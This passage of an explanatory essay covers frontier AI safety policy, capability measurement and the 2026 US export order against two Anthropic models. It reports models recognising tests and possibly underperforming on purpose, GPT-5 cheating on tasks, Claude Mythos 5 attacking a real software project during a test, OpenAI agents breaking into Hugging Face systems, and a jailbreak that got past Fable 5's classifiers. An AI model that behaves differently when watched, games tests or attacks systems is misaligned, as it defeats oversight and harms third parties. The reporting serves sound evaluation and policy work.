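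OpenAI faced the same kind of uncertainty a year later. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cyberattacks. It introduced stricter controls and paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in some training after a separate incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded from further tests that Astra was at the Critical level. Two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI released the model with stronger safeguards and restricted the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a limited group.

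OpenAI halted some of the work and continued the rest under its new controls. It was also up to OpenAI to decide when those controls counted as adequate safeguards, and that determines whether the company kept its promise to halt development. The company has said it will revise the framework.

### What the laws require

Later laws drew heavily on these policies. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, test models against them and choose safeguards. Before releasing a new frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, including the extent to which outsiders were involved. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.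 The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53's main effect on thresholds is that a company can now face a penalty for ignoring its own. The law does not set a score that counts as too high or specify which safeguards a model needs. The risk of a penalty gives companies a reason to keep their promises but also to make vaguer ones.

California's law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's framework addresses risks of death or grave injury to thousands of people, or of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model could therefore pose a catastrophic risk under California law without reaching the level of harm that OpenAI's thresholds were designed to catch. Companies have dealt with such differences by writing separate documents, such as the one OpenAI (2026) published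 in May to explain how its practices match the laws in California and Europe.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor, Kathy Hochul, removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law, though developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident. US federal law has no comparable requirement. The closest measures are voluntary testing under Executive Order 14409 and the export controls imposed on two Anthropic models in June 2026.

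The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test them, including by simulating attacks, and to reduce the risks they find. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Those who sign it must define levels of risk in advance and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risk acceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document for complying with the new laws, defines risk levels for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Each company makes the first assessment of its model's risk, which the Commission can challenge.

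### Why the laws count computing effort

These laws decide which developers they cover mainly by the number of computing operations used to train a model, and none uses a capability test for this purpose. California and New York set the threshold at 10^26 operations. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25, although a developer can contest this and the Commission can designate smaller models. California's main duties apply only to developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million.

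Training compute has practical advantages over a test score as a threshold. Developers can estimate it before training starts, so they know which duties will apply before there is a model to test. It doesn't depend on which questions the testers chose or how hard they tried to bring out the model's abilities. If a law applied only to models that had done well on dangerous tasks, a developer could avoid the law's duties by running weak tests.

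But compute measures what went into a model, not what it can do. Army camps used a similar measure when they chose a recruit's test by his years of schooling. A more efficient training method can produce the same abilities with fewer operations, and better tools can improve a model after training. A fixed compute threshold will therefore miss some dangerous models and cover some harmless ones. These mistakes matter less when the threshold only decides who has to test and report, but they would be a strong objection to using compute to decide which models a company may release.

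### Whether anyone checks the companies' answers

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines how California is putting SB 53 into practice. It describes the law as a way of gathering evidence. Companies know the most about their own models, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices, makes them disclose their reasoning and tries to verify what they say. One author has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the state office that receives incident reports.

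A year after the law passed, California still had to decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks must be and how officials should sort through incident reports. Verification depends heavily on how detailed the frameworks are, because officials can check whether a company kept a promise to run a named test before release but can hardly check a promise to assess risks appropriately. One paper also recommends that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, since without it the state would have to take much of what companies report on trust.

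Outside evaluators already test many frontier models. Casper, Singh and colleagues (2026), in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, looked for public evidence that companies act on the results. They collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. In these reports, 179 findings met their criteria for a significant risk. They found no specific and proportionate response from the company, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, for 154 of those findings (86%).

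Companies may have acted on some of the 86% of warnings recorded as having no response, because a response counted only if it was public and the company explicitly credited the evaluation. A developer that quietly fixed a problem, or had already found it, would appear not to have responded. But outsiders cannot tell a quiet fix from no fix, which is a problem for any system that relies on checking what companies say.

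Governments seldom used findings of possible safety hazards. The study traced 211 of them into public policy and found some use of 40, but only one case of binding action. The company frameworks give evaluators little power to demand a response. OpenAI promises independent tests of a model's abilities only if it thinks a release warrants them and they are "available and feasible". Anthropic must obtain a full outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model past the company's AI research threshold and the public version omits important information. It must also obtain one if the trust that helps govern the company asks. The reviewer may publish its disagreements, but Anthropic does not have to change its decision.

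## What AI capability scores measure

A company deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold has to start from test scores. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found several ways the same score could mean quite different things.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon, one of the most widely quoted measures of AI progress, expresses a model's ability as a length of human work. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time, where length means how long a human expert takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation works it out. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then tries each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve that gives the chance of success,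 p, on a task of length t:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. On the right, α is higher for more able models, and β shows how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which both sides equal zero.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model can work alone. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. The tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours' work for a new hire rather than for someone who already knows the project.

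Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best model of March 2025 had a horizon of about an hour. They estimated that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

A 50% chance of success is too low for most uses, so METR also reports an 80% horizon. In METR's original tasks, β averaged about 0.6, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). At that value, halving the length of a task multiplies the odds of success by e^0.6, or about 1.8. Going from even odds to four to one, which is an 80% chance, therefore takes ln 4 / 0.6 = 2.3 halvings, so the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, which gives an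 80% horizon of about 28 minutes. METR's published figure was 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The same formula gives the following horizons for other success rates.

| Chance of success | Odds | Calculated horizon for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 28 minutes |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 11 minutes |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 41 seconds |

If the slope is similar on the new tasks, a 50% horizon of 27 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 5½ hours.

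The last row is only arithmetic. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) estimates that testing a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks of each length. Even the 80% figure depends heavily on the shape of the curve, because the formula has only two adjustable numbers and cannot fit easy and hard tasks separately. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded on about 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours but had an estimated 50% horizon of 59 minutes. It had failed every task between two and four hours long, which pulled down the whole curve.

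### How precise a horizon is, and what it tracks

METR's estimates have wide margins of error. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By then the best models had solved most of METR's tasks, and few long tasks were left to show where the models would start to fail.

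These intervals leave out error in the human times. METR had no usable human time for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's figure instead. ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the differences between individual workers would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If the human times are all too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor and the growth rate stays the same. The US military's faulty conversion table of 1976 likewise barely changed how recruits ranked.

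In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian examined whether human time is the right scale. Using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, they estimated each task's difficulty for AI from which models had solved it. Difficulty generally rose with human time, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold jump. GPT-5's 80% horizon falls within this flat range, which is another reason to treat it as approximate.

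Their curve was better than METR's at predicting results on tasks it had not been fitted to. They also estimated each model's general ability on the tasks without converting it into time, and after rescaling, these estimates matched METR's time horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's figures may therefore measure general ability at such tasks better than they measure the task length they are named for. Binet similarly said that his scale ranked children without strictly measuring their intelligence.

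Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They assume that the tasks represent real software work and that METR timed people well. They warn that tasks longer than 30 hours may not follow the same curve.

The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR found that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter.

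### Best performance and dependable performance

A 50% success rate can mean that a model has an even chance on every task, or that it always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the others.

When someone uses a model repeatedly, it matters whether a score measures how often the model succeeds at least once or how often it succeeds every time. A model with a 50% chance of success on each attempt will succeed at least once in five attempts 97% of the time, but will succeed in all five only 3% of the time. An attacker who can keep trying cares about getting one success, while a hospital or a bank cares about consistent success.

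In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026), a group of Google researchers, measured the gap between answering a question correctly once and doing so consistently. They developed its 544 questions, which are easy for people, from ones that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to stay right across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

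If the models had failed the same 3% of questions every time, repeating the questions would not have lowered their scores. The fall to 86% means that they sometimes failed questions that they answered correctly on other attempts. A model with a 97% chance of answering correctly on each independent attempt would get a question right five times in a row about 86% of the time, so a 3% error rate on a single attempt is enough to produce this drop.

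The researchers started from known failures, so the 86% does not estimate how often models are dependable in general. Visual perception also accounted for 73% of wrong answers. But the exam supports their argument that ordinary benchmarks, the standard sets of questions developers use to compare models, show a model's best performance and hide its worst. Best performance is usually the right thing to measure in a dangerous-capability evaluation, but problems arise when someone uses the same score to decide that a model is reliable enough to check other models' work or run safety systems.

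### Tools, effort and later improvements

METR scores a model together with its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and returns the results of its actions. METR tries out scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks, corrects failures unrelated to ability, and then runs the main test within a limit on how much text the model may process. Evaluators call this preparation elicitation, and a company that did it badly would get a lower score for the same model.

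In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute tested models on simulated attacks, including one with 32 steps on a corporate network. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Raising it took no extra skill from the person running the model. A tester who stopped at 10 million tokens would therefore have underestimated what an attacker willing to run the same model for longer could do.

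In *Humanity's First Exam*, extra reasoning improved answers to written questions much more than answers to questions about pictures.

A model can also improve after a company has tested and released it. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed additions such as tools, better prompts and scaffolds. Most raised scores on the relevant benchmark by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, usually at a tiny fraction of the original training cost. A score from the day of release can therefore understate what the model can later do.

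Coaching for the eleven-plus raised the worry that children would look more able than they were. Training an AI model on test-like tasks raises a similar worry. METR points out that developers can train models on any task that a computer can mark. A model may then improve more on those tasks than on work that a computer can't mark. Giving a model tools and a large budget during a test is less like coaching, because an attacker can have them too, so a test that includes them is closer to the real situation.

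### Test questions and real work

METR's November update included some tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

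Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are far longer than those AI achieves in research work at OpenAI and Google, based on data the two companies have published. For September 2026, the extrapolation gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes.

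Part of that gap comes from the extrapolation. METR's November figure of 27 hours is a 50% horizon, and the corresponding 80% horizon of about 5½ hours is roughly 27 times OpenAI's figure, not 133 times. The tasks also differ, since employees may give a model problems that nobody could solve, whereas METR can usually check that a person has finished the task. Even so, impossible requests alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large. The gap is good evidence that a benchmark horizon overstates the length of the ordinary research tasks that a company can give a model and expect it to finish.

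Randomised trials offer a more direct test, because they measure what people achieve with the model. On benchmarks in early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do about half of the software tasks that took a person an hour. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, studied 16 developers working on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI tools, which were mostly based on that model and its predecessor. Despite these benchmark results, the tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected to save 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed they had saved 20%.

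One likely reason is that METR's human completion times come from people new to the code. A model that matches a newcomer may be little help to the person who wrote the program, and its mistakes take time to find. The result also shows that users' impressions are weak evidence of how much a model helps them.

Models have improved a great deal since then. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a program for training AI models run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Everyone in this pilot had an AI model, so it shows the gain from one model to another, not the gain over working without AI. It also used a single task whose result a computer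 can measure, and benchmark gains are most likely to carry over to that kind of work.

In biology, a written test and a laboratory trial gave different impressions of how capable the AI models of 2025 were. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) consists of difficult questions about practical laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8% correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of laboratory tasks with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

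The trial had too few successes to rule out a sizeable effect. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and the researchers' later analysis of all the tasks together suggested about 1.4 times as much success, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, people with Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high on written plans as people without it. The two trials differed in their models, participants and tasks, but a large gain in the quality of a plan need not mean an equally large gain in laboratory work. These trials are also weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

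Trials also have weaknesses, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists. If people in the comparison group secretly use AI, the measured uplift is too small. If the developer updates the model during the trial, the result doesn't describe any one version of the model. A trial can take months to run and analyse, so the developer has often replaced the model by the time the results are ready.

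### Models that recognise a test

Children sitting the eleven-plus knew it was a test, and the examiners wanted them to do their best. Some AI evaluations are instead designed to measure how a model behaves when it doesn't detect that it is being tested, so they fail if it does. A model that detects a capability test could also lower its score by doing badly on purpose. A prisoner who could avoid execution with a low IQ score has a similar incentive.

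Models can often tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 prompts and conversation transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means that, given one test and one real case at random, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. The human comparison score was 0.92.

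A model may recognise that it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would. METR looked for deliberate underperformance when it evaluated GPT-5, partly by having an AI system review the model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, although the review found many cases of the model cheating on tasks. Undetected cheating makes scores too high rather than too low. The check for underperformance relies on information from OpenAI and on the written reasoning reflecting what the model is doing.

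The UK AI Security Institute ran into the problem when it studied how Claude models behave. In a July 2026 test with internet access, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, though the institute said this caused no harm. The institute replayed the scenario in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real, uninvolved person, although it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested.

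The newer models may have a lower attack rate because they are better behaved in general, or because they behave better when they suspect a test. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare the same model in situations it believes are tests and in equally risky situations it believes are real, which are difficult to create safely. The finding about real people doesn't settle the question either, because the model may not have believed what the testers told it.

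*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated 19 studies of whether models have traits that could make them hard to control. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same results outside the experiment. The reviewers judged the evidence on whether models understand their own situation to be weak and slightly negative on balance, partly because a model may have memorised facts about itself. But the studies covered systems only up to mid-2025, and a model needs little self-knowledge to notice that a scenario looks artificial.

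### Attempts to model validity

Several researchers have tried to replace lists of such problems with a formal account of what scores measure. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, treats an evaluation of AI agents as a chain of three stages: writing the tasks, simulating the users or surroundings, and judging the result. If the stages keep 70%, 80% and 75% of the valid signal, the whole evaluation keeps at most 42%. Multiplying the percentages is a sensible way to show that errors accumulate along the chain, but Caban presents it as a rough guide, not a theorem. In the benchmarks Caban examined, losses could be measured at the first two stages but not yet at the third.

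Caban's examples are more persuasive than the formula. A review of ten popular benchmarks found flawed tasks in seven, and on one of them an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks. Another study compared nearly 195,000 benchmark questions with the abilities that matter under the EU's AI Act and found no public questions on evading human oversight, self-replication or developing AI without human help. Even accurate scores on those benchmarks would under-represent the abilities that lawmakers were most worried about.

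*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) adapts a method from intelligence research. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists use factor analysis to explain this pattern by a small number of underlying abilities. When researchers do the same with AI benchmarks, they find one dominant ability that mostly reflects how large each model is. This is like testing children aged four to twelve and mistaking the differences due to age for a general ability.

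Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, treats size as one cause of an AI model's abilities and those abilities as causes of its scores, while allowing for measurement error. On results from a public leaderboard, it described the data more simply than ordinary factor analysis. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an existing method that reduces a model's known scores to a few numbers and predicts its other scores from them, without allowing for measurement error. These results are useful evidence that the abilities are more than labels for particular tests. But the leaderboard covered openly available models answering set questions, so the results don't show that the same abilities describe the newest models when they use tools for hours.

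Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that evaluators should define a capability before they test it. Most evaluations report the average over all questions. That makes sense under classical test theory, which treats errors as random, but models also make systematic errors. Rewording a question can change a model's answer, and a benchmark usually contains only one wording of each. Running the benchmark again will repeat any error caused by the wording, just as retesting a child does not correct an error caused by bad norms.

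Jo and Wilson add a separate term for wording to the usual sum of true score and random error, and propose testing several wordings of each question. They do not claim that any one test theory is correct. Under item response theory, which allows questions to differ in difficulty and in how well they separate strong test takers from weak ones, two models with the same percentage can have different estimated abilities. A model near a threshold might cross it under one theory but not another, so a company should choose its theory before it sees the results.

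### Whether a rough measure is good enough

METR responds to many of these criticisms by saying that its chart never needed to be precise. In its note on the limits of time horizons, a METR researcher argues that the growth rate matters more than the figure for any one model. Horizons have grown from seconds to many hours, so a twofold error hardly changes the trend. After enlarging its set of tasks in January 2026, METR (2026) found the same long-run doubling time as before, 196 days, although the comparison reused the old estimates for the earliest models.

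The trend has also predicted later scores fairly well. In January 2026 Cotra forecast that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40. By March she thought this was much too low, but the November figure was 27 hours, close to her forecast.

The reply is convincing for planning ahead. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they would rise from 27 hours to 167 hours, about a month of human work, by September 2027. If the true horizons are shorter by a factor of 2.3, they would reach 167 hours only about four months later, a delay that a government trying to have new rules ready in time can tolerate. Uncertainty about the growth rate matters more, because at the long-run rate horizons would not reach 167 hours until April 2028.

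The same error is much more serious when a rule depends on a single model's score. With an error of a factor of 2.3 in either direction, a model measured at 27 hours could have a true horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. If a rule applied at 24 hours, the model's developer could not tell from the score whether the model was above or below that threshold.

Predicting the next benchmark score is easier than predicting what people will do with a model. In the 1980s, the US military checked its entry scores against hands-on job tests. AI evaluators have only a few comparable trials, mostly small and on older models. The trials from 2025 did not show the gains people expected from the benchmarks.

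## The 2026 US export order on Anthropic's models and the classified federal test

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models three days after their release, because of a finding about one model's safeguards. The same month, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to build a classified test for deciding which models the government should examine before release. Outsiders have seen part of the evidence behind the withdrawal but cannot see the classified test's questions, scores or threshold.

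### Withdrawal and return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), that model can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like they are for help with a cyberattack. The case for releasing Fable 5 therefore depended on how well its safeguards worked, not on a low capability score.

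The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It barred foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which a non-profit group filed in a later lawsuit, states that Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply.

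On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a select group. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts that group at over 100 US companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Foreign partners waited longer for Mythos 5 than American ones. The European Union had received an offer of access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

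### What the research showed

The order came after Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and showed how an attacker could exploit one of them.

The government treated the finding as a threat to national security. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, reports that it made the White House worry about China's access to the model. Officials have not explained publicly why these results were serious enough to justify withdrawing the model.

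Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the day of the order, called the finding narrow and the flaws minor and already known. It did not mention the demonstration of an exploit, which appeared in the company's fuller account on 30 June. By then Anthropic had tested other models on the same problems. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tested could produce the same exploit, including its much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

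Katie Moussouris, who runs the cybersecurity company Luta Security, also read the research. *'It's not a jailbreak'* (Ma, 2026) quotes her as saying that it showed "capabilities defenders need" and that the order was an "own goal" for national defence. She was an outside expert, though Anthropic had given her the research. Amazon declined to discuss the details.

Neither side disputed the first of the four claims behind a rule, that the result is accurate, because Anthropic confirmed what the Amazon researchers had found. They disagreed mainly about the second claim, that the result reflects the named attribute. If the attribute was an attacker's ability to get Mythos-level help from the public model, the result is a poor measure of it, because much weaker models such as Haiku 4.5 can exploit the same flaws.

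Such a test can't show that those abilities were out of reach either. The same bypass might have worked on harder tasks, and testing that would mean trying it on tasks that only Mythos 5 can do. Anthropic says the bypass exposed no such abilities. According to the company, it had deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and the bypass got only requests in this safety margin past them. That is plausible, but the company's account gives no results for harder tasks.

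Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, was among the models that matched Fable 5's results, so the order could not have kept the demonstrated abilities out of China. The reported worry about China makes more sense if officials feared that the bypass might unlock other abilities.

Moussouris's reading doesn't fully answer the government's fear, because finding a flaw is the first step in both repairing and exploiting it. Whether the same result shows a useful ability or a dangerous one depends on who has the model and whether defenders repair the flaw before attackers use it. This concerns the third claim, that the attribute predicts the harm the policy is meant to prevent. Neither side published evidence on how many attacks the bypass was likely to cause.

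Anthropic also disputed the fourth claim, that acting at this level does more good than harm. It argued that applying the government's standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments", since every company's safeguards have narrow weaknesses. That conclusion follows if the standard was that any narrow bypass justifies withdrawing a model, but the government never stated its standard. It may have applied that rule only to models as capable as Mythos 5, in which case few other products would have been affected.

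### What changed before the government lifted the order

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the company says, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which is the usual trade-off of a stricter cut-off.

When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws that had led to the order, so the fix did little to remove that ability from public use. It makes more sense as protection against what users might have gotten from the stronger model through the bypass.

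Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic is the only public source for CAISI's opinion. If CAISI thought this of the old safeguards, its judgement is hard to reconcile with the department's order, unless officials believed that even very strong safeguards were not enough for this model.

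The company also made several promises. It will give government testers earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began to draft a scale for rating jailbreaks by four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
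- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

If Anthropic's account of the Amazon research is accurate, the finding would score low on the first two criteria. A scale like this would have given both sides something specific to argue about in June. But its drafters have a reason to prefer one that rates weaknesses in their own products as minor, so officials or other outsiders would need to check the ratings.

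It is not clear which of these changes persuaded the government. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said only that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove.

The order, the reasons for it and its legal basis were still secret when lawyers began to analyse it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. Under that law the Commerce Department can send a company a private letter requiring a licence for certain exports, and it has often done this for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Those letters usually concerned particular customers, whereas the order to Anthropic applied to every foreign national in the world.

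The department did not explain why it had singled out Anthropic. Some observers suspected a link to an earlier dispute, in which the Department of War labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. In August a federal judge called the government's actions in that dispute "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). The ruling makes the suspicion more understandable but doesn't show why the government issued the export order.

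### Executive Order 14409

Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June, ten days before the export order. The executive order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified benchmark for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. It also required them to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The government therefore restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before the benchmark was due.

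The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which a developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government can choose together to receive the model early. The public might wait longer, although news reports often describe the 30 days as a period before public release. According to Chatham House, the period was reportedly 90 days in an earlier version of the order, before lobbying.

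The director of the National Security Agency helps the Treasury Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop the benchmark and set the threshold, then decides, after consulting other officials, whether a particular model is covered. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, points out that this gives the final decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

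The NSA is a sensible choice to write the test because it has long experience of attacking and defending computer systems, but nobody outside the process has a clear power to correct its mistakes. The director who sets the threshold also applies it to each model, so a threshold set too low might go uncorrected. The NSA may also benefit from early access. Chatham House cites reports that Anthropic's engineers help the agency use Mythos in operations against foreign adversaries. An agency that wants powerful models has some reason to designate more of them as covered. No public evidence shows that this has influenced a decision, but the secrecy would make such evidence hard to find.

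Developers can refuse to hand over a model, but they can't opt out of the designation. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute objected that the NSA uses a benchmark "you can't see or contest" to decide (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2026). Officials share assessments with developers only "as appropriate". The order also includes the standard clause that it creates no right enforceable in court, which leaves a developer with no obvious way to appeal. Joseph Smith's lawyers, by contrast, knew all five of his IQ scores and could argue about each one.

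Outsiders cannot check any of the four claims for this benchmark. To check the score's accuracy, they would need to know how many attempts a model gets and how much its results vary. To judge whether the score reflects cyber capability, they would need to know the kinds of tasks, the tools and the amount of computation involved. To check whether a higher score means more successful attacks, they would need to compare scores with results from real attacks or realistic trials. They can see some effects of a delayed release, but without the threshold and the scores they can't tell whether a different threshold would have been better.

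The US military took more than four years to correct its faulty 1976 conversion table, even though analysts had the data to find the error. A similar mistake in a classified benchmark could last longer, because fewer people would be able to notice it.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

The government was already influencing releases before it completed the framework. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in late June the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners. OpenAI initially released the three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, to a small group. Protect Democracy alleges that the company had negotiated a private agreement with the government. Accounts of the request mention security concerns but no test result, so there is even less to examine than in Anthropic's case.

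OpenAI may have agreed with the government about the risk. But the Commerce Department had also just shut down a competitor's models, which would make any company reluctant to refuse. The White House describes the framework as voluntary, and the text of the executive order supports this, stating that it does not authorise a mandatory licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) nevertheless calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. In practice, companies also have to consider what the government might do under other laws if they decline.

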